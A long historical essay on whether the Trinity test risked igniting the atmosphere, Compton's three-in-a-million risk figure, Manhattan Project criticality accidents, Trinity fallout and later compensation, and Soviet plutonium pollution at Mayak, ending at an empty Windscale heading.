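Bethe recalled that, before the Trinity test, physicists had worked out why the bomb could not ignite the atmosphere. Jason Matheny, then director of the Washington research centre CSET, mistakenly wrote that they did so only afterwards. He also mentioned an account in which Fermi had put the chance of ignition as high as 10%, which is hard to reconcile with Bethe's and Wellerstein's description of Fermi's bets as a joke.

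Konopinski and Teller apparently also wrote a report in 1943. Wellerstein has seen only a reference to it, as LA-001, and does not know whether its reasoning was the same. So we know the theorists had an argument before the test, but not how good it was. The figure of 1.6 comes from the 1946 report and may never have come up in 1945.

The best evidence from close to the time is a letter Teller sent to Fermi on 31 October 1945, three months after Trinity, which Wellerstein quotes on Nuclear Secrecy Blog. Teller wrote that there was "not the remotest possibility" of a hydrogen bomb igniting the air, but that the risks had been greater at the first test because the conclusions then rested on "longer extrapolations from known facts". Teller badly wanted to build the hydrogen bomb, and Wellerstein notes that this gave him a reason to exaggerate the earlier uncertainty so that the new weapon looked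 safe in comparison. Still, Teller had set up the original calculation, and in the letter he admitted that its conclusions had been less certain at the time of the test.

### Compton's three in a million

The most famous figure for the risk comes from a 1959 article by the novelist Pearl Buck in *The American Weekly*, a newspaper supplement. She wrote that Compton told her he would have stopped the project if the chance of vaporising the Earth had proved to be more than about three in a million. By her account, the calculated chance was slightly lower, and the work went on.

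Kent doubts that any meaningful calculation could have produced this figure. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller compared rates of heating and cooling, and found that cooling always exceeded heating. They gave no probability, nor anything from which to derive one. A safety factor of 1.6 means that, on the assumptions made, the reaction always goes out.

Kent still thinks Compton probably said it. If Buck had misunderstood him, Compton could easily have corrected her, and he had good reason to, since her article made him look as if he had gambled with everyone's life. As far as Kent knows, he never corrected her. His silence is weak evidence, because plenty of people ignore what they read about themselves in a Sunday supplement. Philip Ball, who wrote the Nautilus article, points out that many of Compton's words in Buck's article repeat his 1956 memoir almost exactly, and he wonders how much of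 the interview took place.

Bethe rejected the figure but gave two different explanations for it. In 1976 he wrote that Buck had completely misunderstood Compton. In 2000 he told Kent, through an intermediary, that Compton had made up the number "off the top of his head" and that it was "far, far too large". Bethe also said in 1991 that Compton had never seen his calculations or Konopinski's, which fits the second explanation better. Compton may have remembered a level of risk he would have tolerated and, many years later, told the story as if someone had calculated it.

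The figure also changes as people repeat it. Horgan and a Guardian report, archived by News Sniffer as *AI firms warned to calculate threat of super intelligence*, both give it as one in three million, which is one-ninth of Buck's three in a million. The Guardian report covered a proposal by the physicist Max Tegmark and three students that AI companies should calculate the probability of losing control of an all-powerful system. The four call this probability the "Compton constant", although Compton's own figure probably did not come from a calculation.

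If Compton did mean three in a million as a limit, he was prepared to accept up to about 7,000 expected deaths in a world of about 2.3 billion people. Under the simple rule for weighing a risk against a defeat, this is a small loss in a world war. If a defeat would have killed 10 million people, the bomb had only to reduce the chance of defeat by 0.07 percentage points to justify the risk.

Counting future generations reverses the answer. With Kent's rough figure of 10^17 future lives, the same three in a million is an expected loss of 300 billion lives, about 130 times the number of people then alive, and no defeat could outweigh it. Compton seems to have given weight to this argument, because Buck also quoted him as saying that Nazi slavery would be better than running the chance of ending mankind. Taken literally, that statement rules out any chance at all, including three in a million.

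### How far to trust the calculation

In 1976 Bethe wrote that ignition "is not a matter of probabilities; it is simply impossible". He was right about the physics, but a physicist in 1945 could not observe that ignition was impossible, and had to ask how likely it was that the argument for this contained a mistake.

The argument-failure formula of Ord and colleagues applies directly. If the argument against ignition is sound, the risk is zero, so the total risk is the chance that the argument is flawed multiplied by the chance of ignition if it is. Nobody estimated these probabilities at the time, and the ones below are invented to show how checking changes the result.

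| State of the argument | Chance it is flawed | Chance of ignition if flawed | Overall risk | Expected deaths among 2.3 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One physicist's quick estimate | 1 in 20 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 2,000 | 1,150,000 |
| A detailed calculation on pessimistic assumptions | 1 in 200 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 200,000 | 11,500 |
| The same, plus a second argument with a 1-in-50 chance of failing if the first fails | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10 million | 230 |

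The calculated risk is zero in all three rows. A government that treated that zero as the actual risk would see no reason to pay for the work in the second or third row, although that work cuts the overall risk by a factor of 5,000. In this example, a detailed calculation alone would still leave a risk higher than Compton's three in a million.

The scientists' record on related problems is some guide to the first column. In the same summer of 1942, the Berkeley group thought that an atomic bomb would easily ignite liquid deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen. Bethe admitted that they were wrong and that igniting it is very difficult. That mistake is mildly reassuring, since it exaggerated the danger. But theorists also underestimated dangers, most seriously in 1954, when the yield of the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb test was far higher than they had predicted.

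The pessimistic assumptions in LA-602 mostly affect the second column. If the report was wrong about how readily nitrogen fuses, or about how much energy each reaction releases, it almost certainly overstated the danger. Its conclusion was more vulnerable to something it had left out altogether, and its caveat about another mode of burning concerned that possibility.

In 1946 Bethe gave a second argument, from astronomy. The elements abundant in air and water are also abundant in stars, whose centres are about 20 times hotter than the air around a bomb. If the nuclei of these elements reacted easily at such temperatures, the stars would already have used them up. He called this supplementary evidence because estimates of the temperatures inside stars also depend on theory. For the same reason, the table gives the second argument a substantial chance of failing along with the first.

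Bethe's main argument differed somewhat from Konopinski's. Konopinski and his co-authors showed that air would cool down even if it were heated to temperatures no bomb could reach, while Bethe showed that air heated by a bomb would be too cold to react. Both arguments would have to contain a serious mistake before there was reason to worry. This is much better than relying on a single calculation, though both arguments used the same theory of how nuclei penetrate the barrier between them.

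### Who knew, and who could have refused

In Bethe's account, the question went from Teller to Oppenheimer and from Oppenheimer to Compton. It seems to have gone no higher. A reader's comment on Nuclear Secrecy Blog reports that Daniel Ellsberg, in *The Doomsday Machine*, found no evidence that the scientists ever told the civilian authorities. The report is second-hand and papers may be missing, but if it is right, neither President Roosevelt nor President Truman had a chance to refuse the risk.

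Compton and Oppenheimer could have stopped the work, or at least pressed their superiors to stop it. Both were physicists with a large stake in the bomb. For such decisions, Kent advises that people agree on the acceptable level of risk beforehand and include experts with no stake in the experiment. The limit Compton recalled, if it was real, might meet the first condition, although he kept it to himself until the 1950s. Wartime secrecy made the second very hard to meet, because almost every physicist in the country who understood the problem and had permission to discuss it was working on the bomb.

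Unlike Moulton and the managers of Brunner Mond at Silvertown, the insiders would die with their families and everybody else if they were wrong. This strong reason to be careful probably made them honest about the physics, but it gave them no way to know whether the rest of the world, including neutral countries, would have accepted a risk of three in a million for the sake of an Allied bomb.

### Speer, Heisenberg and Hitler

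Albert Speer, Hitler's armaments minister, described a similar fear in his memoir, *Inside the Third Reich*. In 1942 the physicist Werner Heisenberg and his colleagues told German military leaders about the possibility of a uranium bomb. Speer asked Heisenberg whether a chain reaction could be kept under control with absolute certainty, but got no final answer. Speer wrote that Hitler was "plainly not delighted" at the thought that the Earth under his rule might become a glowing star, and that he sometimes joked that scientists might one day set the globe on fire.

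Teller worried about fusion in nitrogen, whereas Speer seems to have imagined that the fission in the bomb might spread to ordinary matter. Fission could not spread that way, because a fission chain reaction needs a material such as uranium-235 and ends once the bomb has blown itself apart. According to Nautilus, the two politicians barely understood the science.

The story is weak evidence of what Hitler decided. Speer was writing more than twenty years later, after a prison sentence for war crimes, and had an obvious interest in how readers saw him. He is the only witness to Hitler's reaction whom Yiu and Nautilus cite. The comment about Ellsberg on Nuclear Secrecy Blog also says that Hitler turned down the bomb when he heard of the danger, but Speer did not claim this in the passage that Yiu and Nautilus quote. The German effort stalled mainly because the scientists doubted they could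 deliver a bomb in time to affect the war, and the money went to the V-2 rocket instead.

The fear may have reached Germany's head of government, in a garbled form and without a calculation. The American calculation was much better, but there is no sign that the president ever heard about the fear.

### From Bridgman's letter to Weaver and Wood

The question came up again in early 1946, when the Navy was planning tests in the Pacific that would include an underwater explosion. Percy Bridgman, a Nobel laureate who worked on high pressures, wrote to Bethe that a bomb might start a fusion reaction in the water. He admitted that he was ignorant of nuclear physics, but wrote that the case for "running even the slightest risk of such a colossal catastrophe" looked exceedingly weak to an outsider.

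Bridgman did not really expect the world to end. Nuclear Secrecy Blog describes his main concern as a public reaction strong enough to destroy scientific freedom if people learned that physicists had relied on flimsy evidence. On 13 March 1946 Norris Bradbury, Oppenheimer's successor at Los Alamos, forwarded the letter to General Leslie Groves, the head of the bomb project. Whether the letter changed anything is unclear, though Wellerstein wonders whether it prompted LA-602 five months later.

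The Bulletin published Bethe's article two days after Bradbury forwarded the letter. Bethe wrote that many scientists had recently asked him about the danger, and he called their concern "very well taken". One question was why the Sun can burn steadily if water can't. Bethe answered that the Sun is so large that its radiation takes a very long time to escape, so its centre stays hot, whereas a bomb heats a small volume that loses its heat almost at once. Even at the temperature of a star's centre, the reaction between hydrogen and carbon nuclei takes millions of years, about 10^14 times as long as an explosion. Pure deuterium could not sustain a reaction at that temperature either, and seawater contains very little of it.

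Bethe also replied to the objection that physicists were extrapolating beyond what they knew. He agreed that extrapolating to higher energies than anyone has studied is dangerous, because new phenomena will appear there. But the particles around a bomb have less energy than those in ordinary laboratory experiments, and the theory had worked well in low-energy tests. The chief danger was an unknown resonance, an energy at which a reaction suddenly becomes much more likely. Even when he allowed for the strongest possible resonance, his estimate fell many powers of ten short of a chain reaction. He still wrote that a detailed check would be "absolutely essential" before anyone tested an improved bomb.

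Bethe ended by comparing the remote chance that the theory was wrong with the much greater danger of a nuclear war. He did not offer this as a reason to run the planned tests, which he had criticised on other grounds. Other people have used such comparisons to justify risks, and Kent objects that one large risk does not make it acceptable to add another that is easy to avoid.

The last public dispute began in 1975, when the radiation physicist H. C. Dudley warned in the same journal of an "ultimate catastrophe". He took the three-in-a-million figure from Buck's article and treated it as an official estimate. Bethe's denial was a reply to Dudley. According to Yiu, Roger Batzel, the director of the Livermore weapons laboratory, wrote to the Department of Energy that even bombs of unrealistically high yield could not set off a reaction in air or sea. His letter was classified, so it could not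 reassure the public. LA-602 remained secret until 1973 according to Nautilus, or 1979 according to Wiescher and Langanke.

Dudley had little support among physicists, but he made a reasonable request that the old calculations be repeated on a modern computer. This seems to have led to a 1979 paper by Thomas Weaver and Lowell Wood of Livermore. They examined the conditions a nuclear detonation would need to travel an arbitrarily great distance through a layer of air or water. They considered waves in which the radiation is about as hot as the matter and waves in which the matter is much hotter. This addressed the gap that Konopinski, Marvin and Teller had left when they conceded that some other kind of burning might be possible. Weaver and Wood concluded that neither the atmosphere nor the oceans could sustain such a detonation "under any circumstances".

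They also calculated that if seawater held 20 times as much deuterium as it does, a bomb of 20 million megatons could ignite it. The largest bomb ever exploded, the Soviet Tsar Bomba of 1961, yielded 50 megatons, 1/400,000 as much.

### Whether the scientists accepted the risk

The people who did the calculations do not seem to have thought they were risking the planet at Trinity. Teller raised the possibility three years before the test, and design work in those years could not ignite anything. The project therefore had time to answer the question before the test, time the army did not give itself with the yellow fever vaccine. Bethe's account of his certainty is a late recollection, but the official technical history that the philosopher David Hawkins wrote in 1947 also states that energy loss would exceed production at any temperature.

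Compton is the exception. If he said what Buck reported, he believed there was a real chance of ending life on Earth and was willing to accept it. According to Bethe, he believed this because nobody had shown him the calculations. His reason for accepting the risk had also weakened by the time of the test, since Germany had surrendered in May 1945 and the choice was no longer between the bomb and Nazi rule.

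The war lowered the standard of proof in one respect. Compton and Oppenheimer had concluded in 1942 that experiments were necessary, but physicists did not measure nitrogen fusion until the 1950s. They relied instead on theory and a worst-case assumption about how readily the nuclei react. This was sound, because a measurement was very unlikely to show the nuclei reacting more readily than assumed. An outside reviewer might well have accepted this approach, but secrecy prevented any outside review.

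In the Trinity case, a few insiders checked their own work, did it well and told almost nobody. The case is a poor precedent for the claim that governments will knowingly gamble with human survival in a war. The insiders' confidence also covered only ignition, not the radioactive fallout that would reach people living near the test site.

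## Reactors, bomb tests and hand-run experiments in the Manhattan Project, 1942–1946

The feared ignition of the air never happened, but the Manhattan Project, the wartime American bomb programme, also faced real dangers, several of which involved criticality. An assembly of uranium or plutonium becomes critical when each fission triggers, on average, exactly one more, and above that point the reaction grows. The amount of material needed depends on its shape and surroundings. Water slows neutrons, which makes them better at splitting uranium, and dense materials around the assembly reflect escaping neutrons back into it.

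### The first reactor, Chicago, 1942

Compton's Chicago laboratory had to show that a controlled chain reaction was possible before the army could build reactors to make plutonium. Compton first planned to build the experimental reactors, or piles, on the university campus. The S-1 Executive Committee, which oversaw the bomb work for the government, decided that a forest preserve southwest of the city would be safer, according to the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *Chicago, IL*.

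Builders were due to finish the forest site at Argonne on 20 October 1942, but they went on strike. By late October it was clear that the site would not be ready until the end of the year, according to UChicago News' *Race to the first nuclear chain reaction*. The uranium and graphite would arrive sooner, so in early November Fermi proposed building the pile under the stands of Stagg Field, the university's disused football ground, according to the encyclopedia entry *Chicago Pile 1*. The pile first ran on 2 December, so the move saved at least four weeks. That time seemed valuable because of a pervasive fear that Germany would get the bomb first, which WBEZ's *Did City Officials Know About The Manhattan Project's Work In Chicago?* describes.

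The case for building a pile in a city rested on Fermi's calculations. He estimated that each fission released 1.73 neutrons on average, so a pile could lose up to 0.73 neutrons per fission and still sustain a chain reaction. His estimate was low (physicists now use about 2.4), but he did not have to rely on it because his group had measured how neutrons multiplied in a series of smaller piles.

He thought the pile could be controlled mainly because a small share of the neutrons, under 1%, emerge seconds or even a minute after the fission that produced them. As long as a pile needs these late neutrons to stay critical, its power rises slowly enough for a person to push in a rod. On the day, the reaction doubled roughly every two minutes.

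All the shutdown devices used cadmium, which absorbs neutrons. One physicist moved a control rod by hand. Another rod would drop automatically if the counters passed a set level. A weighted emergency rod called "zip" hung from a rope, which a man stood ready to cut with an axe. Others stood above the pile, ready to drench it with cadmium solution. No two devices depended on the same motor, rope or person. That morning the automatic rod dropped early because someone had set its trigger too low, and Fermi sent everybody to lunch. In the afternoon the pile ran for a few minutes at about half a watt. It had no cooling and no radiation shield, but at that power it needed little of either.

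Compton later said that he had told neither Robert Hutchins, the university's president, nor the mayor, according to The Caucus Blog (2021). He explained in his memoir that Hutchins could not have judged the hazard himself and would have had to refuse to protect the university, and that refusing would have been wrong. In effect, Compton did not ask because he expected a no. Hutchins probably could not have checked the physics, but he could have asked for an outside opinion or for evidence that four weeks mattered.

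Compton had not told the S-1 committee or Groves either, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*. When they found out in November, Groves and a group of scientists including Oppenheimer spent several days satisfying themselves that the pile posed little danger. This review came before the experiment, but all the reviewers belonged to the project.

The risk at Stagg Field was probably small. According to the Atomic Heritage Foundation, when Fermi was asked what he would do if something went wrong, he replied, "I will walk away – leisurely". The exception was also temporary, because workers soon took the pile apart and rebuilt it at Argonne behind concrete.

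But people could trust such calculations too much. In November 1943 the directors of a larger reactor at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, left strict instructions not to let it go critical until they arrived in the morning. *History and accomplishments of the Oak Ridge graphite reactor* (Snell and Weinberg, 1964) reports that the night crew had to wake them at four. The crew were keen, and somebody had overestimated the critical mass, a dangerous error because the reactor would go critical with less fuel than expected. Louis Slotin, the physicist who knocked on the directors' doors, died in a criticality accident less than three years later.

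### Stored uranium at Oak Ridge, 1944

Oak Ridge also had plants that enriched uranium, raising its share of the isotope that fissions easily. The army told staff only what they needed for their own jobs. Some officers knew roughly how much enriched uranium a bomb required and that no room held that much, but they did not know that uranium dissolved in water can go critical with far less.

Emilio Segrè, a physicist from Los Alamos, visited the Oak Ridge plant and saw workers wheeling containers of uranium solution around as if it were any other chemical. Oppenheimer then sent Richard Feynman, aged 26, because officials at the plant lacked up-to-date safety information, according to Explore Oak Ridge's *How a 26-year-old physicist may have saved Oak Ridge from nuclear disaster*. Feynman found the situation worse than Segrè had reported. Segrè had noticed boxes of uranium stacked in one room,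 but not the boxes stacked on the other side of the wall.

The army told Feynman not to explain the danger to the staff. He replied, as Oppenheimer had suggested, that "Los Alamos cannot be responsible for the safety of the Oak Ridge Plant unless" the staff knew how the material behaved (Feynman's own account, quoted in Going Postal's *Richard Phillips Feynman*). The army gave way, Feynman explained the physics, and the engineers redesigned the storage.

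Feynman told this story decades later and enjoyed telling stories, so he may have polished the dialogue. But the hazard was real. In 1958 a uranium solution went critical in a drum at the same plant and irradiated eight workers, all of whom survived.

The secrecy rule had a sound purpose, keeping the bomb from the enemy, but it also left the people stacking the boxes unable to tell when a stack was dangerous. Making an exception for a few engineers reduced secrecy very little. Unusually for the wartime cases, the rule that was relaxed had been created by the emergency itself.

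### The Trinity test: site, date and weather

The plutonium bomb worked by implosion, in which explosives squeeze the metal until it is far above critical. This design was much less certain to work than the uranium bomb's. A dud over Japan would have lost the element of surprise and given the enemy the plutonium, according to *The Trinity Test*, part of the CDC's study of releases from Los Alamos.

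The planners considered eight test sites, looking for one far from towns but close to Los Alamos. Groves favoured one in California until he learned he would need permission from General Patton, whom he couldn't stand. The New Mexico site he settled on was at least 12 miles from the nearest homes to the north and west, and 27 to 30 miles from the nearest towns.

On 7 May 1945 the team held a rehearsal with 108 tons of ordinary explosive and a small amount of radioactive solution. Scaling up from smaller experiments, they expected about 10% of the radioactivity to stay in the soil near the crater, but only about 2% did, because the updraft from a large explosion carried off more than they had allowed for. The team had this warning ten weeks before the real test.

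The date of the Trinity test depended partly on diplomacy. Truman was about to meet Stalin and Churchill at Potsdam, and Groves asked for a test on 14 July so that the results would be known there. The test team wanted 17 July, and they settled on 16 July. Jack Hubbard, the meteorologist, had named 18 to 21 July as the best dates and 12 to 14 July as second best. He expected thunderstorms on the 16th but agreed that the test could go ahead.

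It rained that night, so Groves and Oppenheimer postponed the shot from 4 a.m. to 5.30 a.m. Oppenheimer also told two colleagues not to fly over the site to drop instruments, because the storm made the flight too dangerous. The bomb exploded at about 5.29 a.m. with a force of about 21 kilotons. Los Alamos theorists had predicted 5 to 10.

Waiting a few days would have done little diplomatic harm. The conference lasted until 2 August, and Truman did not mention the weapon to Stalin until 24 July. Waiting might have slightly delayed the use of the bomb against Japan. It is less clear whether better weather would have protected the people downwind. On 22 July Stafford Warren, the project's chief medical officer, wrote privately to a colleague, "Boy what a narrow escape" (quoted in National Security Archive, 2024). Unsettled winds had scattered the cloud by chance, and he thought many people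 would have died if the fallout had come down in the steady wind the planners had wanted.

### Late planning for fallout

Five years before the Trinity test, the physicists Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls warned that wind would spread radioactive material from a bomb and kill civilians, according to *Fallout from the Trinity nuclear test*. Yet the planners treated fallout as a minor problem until a few weeks before the test. They had bought a 214-ton steel vessel to save the plutonium if the bomb failed, but decided not to use it.

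In June the Los Alamos scientists Joseph Hirschfelder and John Magee warned of a "definite danger" that radioactive dust would force the evacuation of nearby towns. They calculated that a person there could receive about 22 roentgens (R, a unit of gamma-ray and X-ray exposure) in the hours after the test. The limit for Los Alamos staff was 0.1 R a day. Hirschfelder and Magee suggested covering the ground at the site with crushed rock, concrete and oil. Hirschfelder recalled that very few people believed them.

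James Nolan, a Los Alamos doctor, took a plan for monitoring and evacuation to Groves, who asked him whether he was "a Hearst propagandist", a reference to the newspaper chain known for its sensational stories. Warren had to intervene before Groves approved the plan. Groves feared both publicity and lawsuits, and he wanted measurements that would help the army contest claims. Johnson notes that the general statute letting people sue the US government for negligence dates only from 1946, the year after the test. There was no regulator, but the fear of lawsuits, even under rather weak law, gave the army a reason to take measurements that a regulator might otherwise have required. The same fear also gave it a reason not to look too closely at what had happened.

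For staff at Trinity, the planners replaced the daily limit with 5 R at one exposure. This resembled a waiver, since they wrote the higher limit down beforehand. Two days before the test, Warren and Louis Hempelmann, who headed the medical group, set limits for the public of 75 R over two weeks and 15 R per hour. The two-week limit was 54 times what the daily limit allowed staff over the same period, and the public had not been told. The limits covered only radiation from outside the body, not dust that people breathed in or swallowed.

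The army stationed between 144 and 160 men nearby in case of an evacuation, according to *Project Trinity, 1945-1946*, an official report. They had tents and food for about 450 people for two days. Groves had also prepared a cover story about gas shells, which would have let the army move people out without mentioning a bomb. He rejected the idea of warning residents in advance.

### The families nobody evacuated

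At first the monitors thought the cloud would travel northwest, but most of it went northeast. Their radios failed or went out of range. One monitor, Arthur Breslow, had forgotten his respirator and breathed through a slice of bread. At 8.49 a.m., four miles east of the village of Bingham, a team measured 6.5 R per hour, which they judged close to the evacuation limit. The rates there then fell, and the evacuation detachment went home at 1 p.m. Two hours later, monitors still measured 7 R per hour on a road northeast of Bingham.

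The highest readings came from a gorge that the monitors called Hot Canyon. The CDC study reports that Los Alamos scientists later estimated the two-week gamma dose at several places. The doses here are for a person standing outdoors.

| Place | Highest rate on test day (R per hour) | Two-week dose (R) |
|---|---|---|
| Bingham | 3.3 | 15 |
| White Store | 3 | 19 |
| Ratliff ranch | not measured | 47 |
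| Hot Canyon | about 20 | 100 |
| Limit for the public | 15 | 75 |

Army agents had mapped everybody they could find within 40 miles, but they missed the Ratliffs, an elderly couple living with their grandson about a mile from the worst readings. Two doctors came across the house the next day and decided the radiation there did not justify a hasty evacuation. The army had also missed a second ranch, the Wilsons'.

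The Ratliffs' estimated dose was about 33 times the staff limit but below the limit for the public, so a complete map would not have triggered an evacuation under that rule. The more serious fault was the rule itself, which allowed such a dose and did not account for other ways of being exposed. The Ratliffs drank rainwater that ran off their tin roof into a cistern, and it rained the night after the test. Moving the family on 17 July, or telling them to drink something else, would have prevented part of the harm at almost no cost.

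Instead, doctors and intelligence agents visited the ranch at least seven times over two years on various pretexts. They did not give the real reason, even after the bombing of Japan had made the project public. Hempelmann later said that a few people were probably overexposed but that nobody could prove it. "So we just assumed we got away with it," he said.

The project protected its own people better. History Weblog's *The First Atomic Bomb* (2022), which reprints the official report, describes film-badge readings for about 700 people, but for only 44 of the evacuation detachment. At Los Alamos, doctors swabbed plutonium workers' noses to check what they had inhaled, but nobody did this for the ranchers. After the test, Warren told Groves that the next site should have no population within 150 miles.

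### Dose reconstructions and compensation

When the CDC study appeared, no published dose estimate had included what local people ate, drank and breathed. The study concluded that internal doses could have posed significant risks. According to the National Security Archive, the National Cancer Institute has since estimated that Trinity's fallout caused 9.7% of thyroid cancers among people living in New Mexico in 1945, but 0.3% of all their cancers. More than 70% of the extra cases would be in five counties.

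In *Reconstruction of fallout deposition from U.S. atmospheric nuclear tests*, Philippe, Alzner and colleagues (2023) combined weather records with a model of how particles travel and found that Trinity's fallout reached 46 states within ten days. Their estimates agree well with earlier ones for comparable Nevada tests. But they estimated the fallout that landed on the ground, not the doses people absorbed, so their map can't show how many people fell ill.

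The evidence on infants is weaker. Cordova (2021), a campaigner for people downwind, gave Congress a 1947 letter to Warren whose writer recalled about 35 infant deaths in one place in August 1945. A recollection from two years later, without figures for other months, can't establish the cause, but it was a good reason to investigate.

Congress set up compensation in 1990 for people downwind of the Nevada test site but left out New Mexico. The government argued that it had too little data on Trinity, according to Military Times' *Bad actors use bogus offers to go after payouts to families* (2026). Data were lacking partly because the Manhattan Project had not measured what residents inhaled or swallowed. A law signed on 4 July 2025 extended compensation to New Mexico.

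People who lived in New Mexico for at least a year between September 1944 and November 1962 and developed one of 19 cancers can claim $100,000, according to KRWG's *New Mexicans receive first $100K payments under radiation exposure law* (2026). By the cancer institute's estimate, most of them would probably have had cancer anyway. All of them are eligible because nobody can tell which cases the fallout caused, and the period also covers fallout from Nevada.

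By 17 November 2026 the Justice Department had awarded more than $1 billion to newly eligible claimants, not all of them in New Mexico (Justice Department, 2026). It had approved over 14,000 of more than 67,000 claims, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Radiation Compensation Program Awards Top $1 Billion* (2026). Claims are due by the end of 2027. In July 2026 members of Congress announced a bill to extend the deadline by 15 years and cover more illnesses, according to KANW's *New Mexico advocates back effort to expand federal radiation exposure compensation program* (2026).

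### Experiments by hand at Los Alamos

Physicists at Los Alamos needed to know exactly how much uranium or plutonium makes a critical mass, and they often found out by moving pieces together by hand while monitoring a neutron counter. Otto Frisch once leaned over a stack of uranium, and his body reflected enough neutrons back into it to start a reaction. He noticed the counter's lamps glowing steadily and knocked the stack apart. He later estimated that two more seconds would have killed him.

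In early 1945 Frisch designed a more daring experiment, in which a small block of uranium compound fell through a hole in a larger assembly that was almost critical. For a fraction of a second, as the block passed through, the reaction grew as it does in a bomb, without needing the late neutrons that had made the Chicago pile controllable. Feynman compared the experiment to tickling the tail of a sleeping dragon, and it became known as the Dragon. The block never stuck, but if it had, the reaction could have killed the people nearby.

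The Dragon experiment confirmed how much enriched uranium a bomb needed, according to the National Security Archive, and this helped persuade Oppenheimer that the uranium bomb needed no full test. A test would have used up scarce uranium and spread more fallout.

On the night of 21 August 1945, six days after Japan announced its surrender, Harry Daghlian was stacking heavy tungsten carbide bricks, which reflect neutrons, around a 6.2-kilogram plutonium core. Only a guard was in the room with him, although the rules forbade working alone. The counters showed that one more brick would take the core past critical. As he drew the brick back, he dropped it on the pile. He pulled the pile apart with his hands and died 25 days later.

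The laboratory then required at least two people and two monitoring instruments for such work and began designing remotely operated equipment, but it let the hand experiments continue in the meantime.

On 21 May 1946 Slotin was showing a colleague how to lower a beryllium half-shell over the same core. The procedure called for spacers to keep the shell from closing, but Slotin had removed them and was holding the shell up with a screwdriver, which slipped. He threw the shell off at once but died nine days later. The seven other people in the room survived the immediate effects. The rule against working alone could not prevent a slip of the hand, and giving the demonstration in front of colleagues exposed more people to its consequences.

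Both deaths came after the fighting had stopped, so winning the war could not justify the risk. The laboratory still had weapons work to do, including preparations for tests in the Pacific that summer, but a few weeks' delay would no longer have prolonged the war. It is harder to attribute the habit of stacking assemblies by hand to the war, because physicists had always done it that way and no plutonium laboratory existed before the war for comparison. The war accounts for the lack of better equipment at Los Alamos in August 1945 far more than for Slotin's use of a screwdriver nine months later, when spacers were available and took no extra time to use.

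Los Alamos ended hand assembly only after Slotin's death, when it moved the work to machines that staff ran from about a quarter of a mile away. It could have done so earlier. A mechanism had already handled the Dragon, a more dangerous experiment than Daghlian's or Slotin's, and a dropped brick had already killed Daghlian. Los Alamos had forced a change at Oak Ridge by refusing to take responsibility for the plant, but nobody outside Los Alamos could put the same pressure on its own physicists.

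## Reactors and nuclear weapons in the Cold War, 1948–1968

Daghlian and Slotin died after the fighting had stopped, and over the next two decades governments went on taking large nuclear risks without a world war to justify them. Soviet leaders feared an American attack they could not answer in kind, American leaders feared a surprise attack, and British leaders feared that a test ban would take effect before they had a hydrogen bomb. Stevens (2001), in *The Origins and Evolution of S2C at Sandia National Laboratories*, described three decades of safety work at Sandia, the American laboratory that engineers the non-nuclear parts of nuclear weapons. Staff there felt a similar urgency. They saw the programme as a "moral equivalent of war" and treated delivery dates as "absolute requirements", and as far as Stevens knew, they never missed one.

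### Mayak and the Techa river

Mayak, in the southern Urals, was the first Soviet plant to make plutonium for weapons. It started up in 1948, when only the United States had atomic bombs and Stalin wanted one without delay. The plant had a single reactor and very little spare uranium. Within months the aluminium tubes that held the fuel began to corrode. According to histories of the Soviet project, workers pulled the fuel out in early 1949, sorted it by hand and reloaded the pieces that were still usable. Waiting for fresh fuel would have been safer for the workers but would have delayed the first bomb, which the Soviet Union tested on 29 August 1949.

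Researchers have since reconstructed the doses of Mayak's workers, but the averages cover whole years or careers, so they can't isolate the dose from that one job. Dose is measured in grays (Gy), the radiation energy absorbed per kilogram of the body, and several grays at once are often fatal. *Mortality of populations potentially exposed to ionising radiation, 1953–2010*, a study of the closed city where the workers lived, reports that average doses from outside the body were about 0.2 Gy a year or higher until 1953. In recent decades the average has been at most 0.005 Gy a year. Some workers accumulated as much as 10 Gy over the years. Workers also breathed in plutonium dust, especially between 1949 and 1958, when they had no respirators.

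A minority of Mayak workers received much higher doses than the rest. *Risk of stomach cancer incidence in a cohort of Mayak PA workers* reports that men's career gamma doses to the stomach averaged 0.48 Gy, with a median of 0.19 Gy and a maximum of 7.35 Gy. *Risk of mortality from diseases of the circulatory system* covers 22,377 workers, 43 of whom had suffered acute radiation sickness after intense exposure to gamma rays and neutrons. Neutrons in that quantity suggest a chain reaction, so those cases probably came from criticality accidents rather than from sorting used fuel.

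It is hard to say which exposure rule failed at Mayak. The Los Alamos limit of 0.1 R a day would have allowed roughly 0.3 Gy over 300 working days, so an average year at Mayak was within the American limit on paper. But most American staff stayed well below that limit. *Correction of confidence intervals in excess relative risk models* reports that average career doses at Mayak were substantially larger than those at Hanford, the American plutonium plant, and those of Japanese atomic bomb survivors. It attributes the exposure to inadequate knowledge of radioactive materials. Ignorance can't be the whole explanation, because Mayak monitored its workers from the start and someone saw the readings.

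The bomb deadline explains the pollution of the Techa river much less well. Mayak discharged about 10^17 becquerels of liquid waste into the river between 1949 and 1959 (a becquerel, or Bq, is one radioactive decay per second). More than 30,000 people lived in the riverside villages, as Shishkina, Napier and colleagues (2023) report in *Dose estimates and their uncertainties for use in epidemiological studies*. About 95% of the radioactivity entered the water between March 1950 and November 1951, according to *Breast cancer incidence following low-dose rate environmental exposure*. That was about 1.5 × 10^14 Bq a day for 21 months, beginning half a year after the first Soviet bomb test. The Soviet government may well have thought the emergency was continuing, since it had a handful of bombs against several hundred American ones. But storing the waste would have required money and perhaps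 reduced output, and no particular test depended on avoiding that expense or loss of output.

The villagers drank the river water and cooked with it. Contamination generally fell with distance from the discharge point (Standring, Dowdall and Strand, 2009, *Overview of Dose Assessment Developments and the Health of Riverside Residents*). Doctors diagnosed chronic radiation syndrome, an illness that follows damage to the bone marrow, in people who used the river. *Stochastic parametric skeletal dosimetry model for humans* also reports that leukaemia rose with the dose to the marrow in a cohort of about 30,000 residents.

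Mayak cut its discharges into the river sharply in late 1951, when it began sending most of the waste to Lake Karachay, which has no outlet. On 29 September 1957, eleven days before a fire at a British reactor, a waste storage tank at Mayak exploded and released 7.4 × 10^16 Bq into the air, about three-quarters of what the river had received in ten years.

### The Windscale fire, 1957

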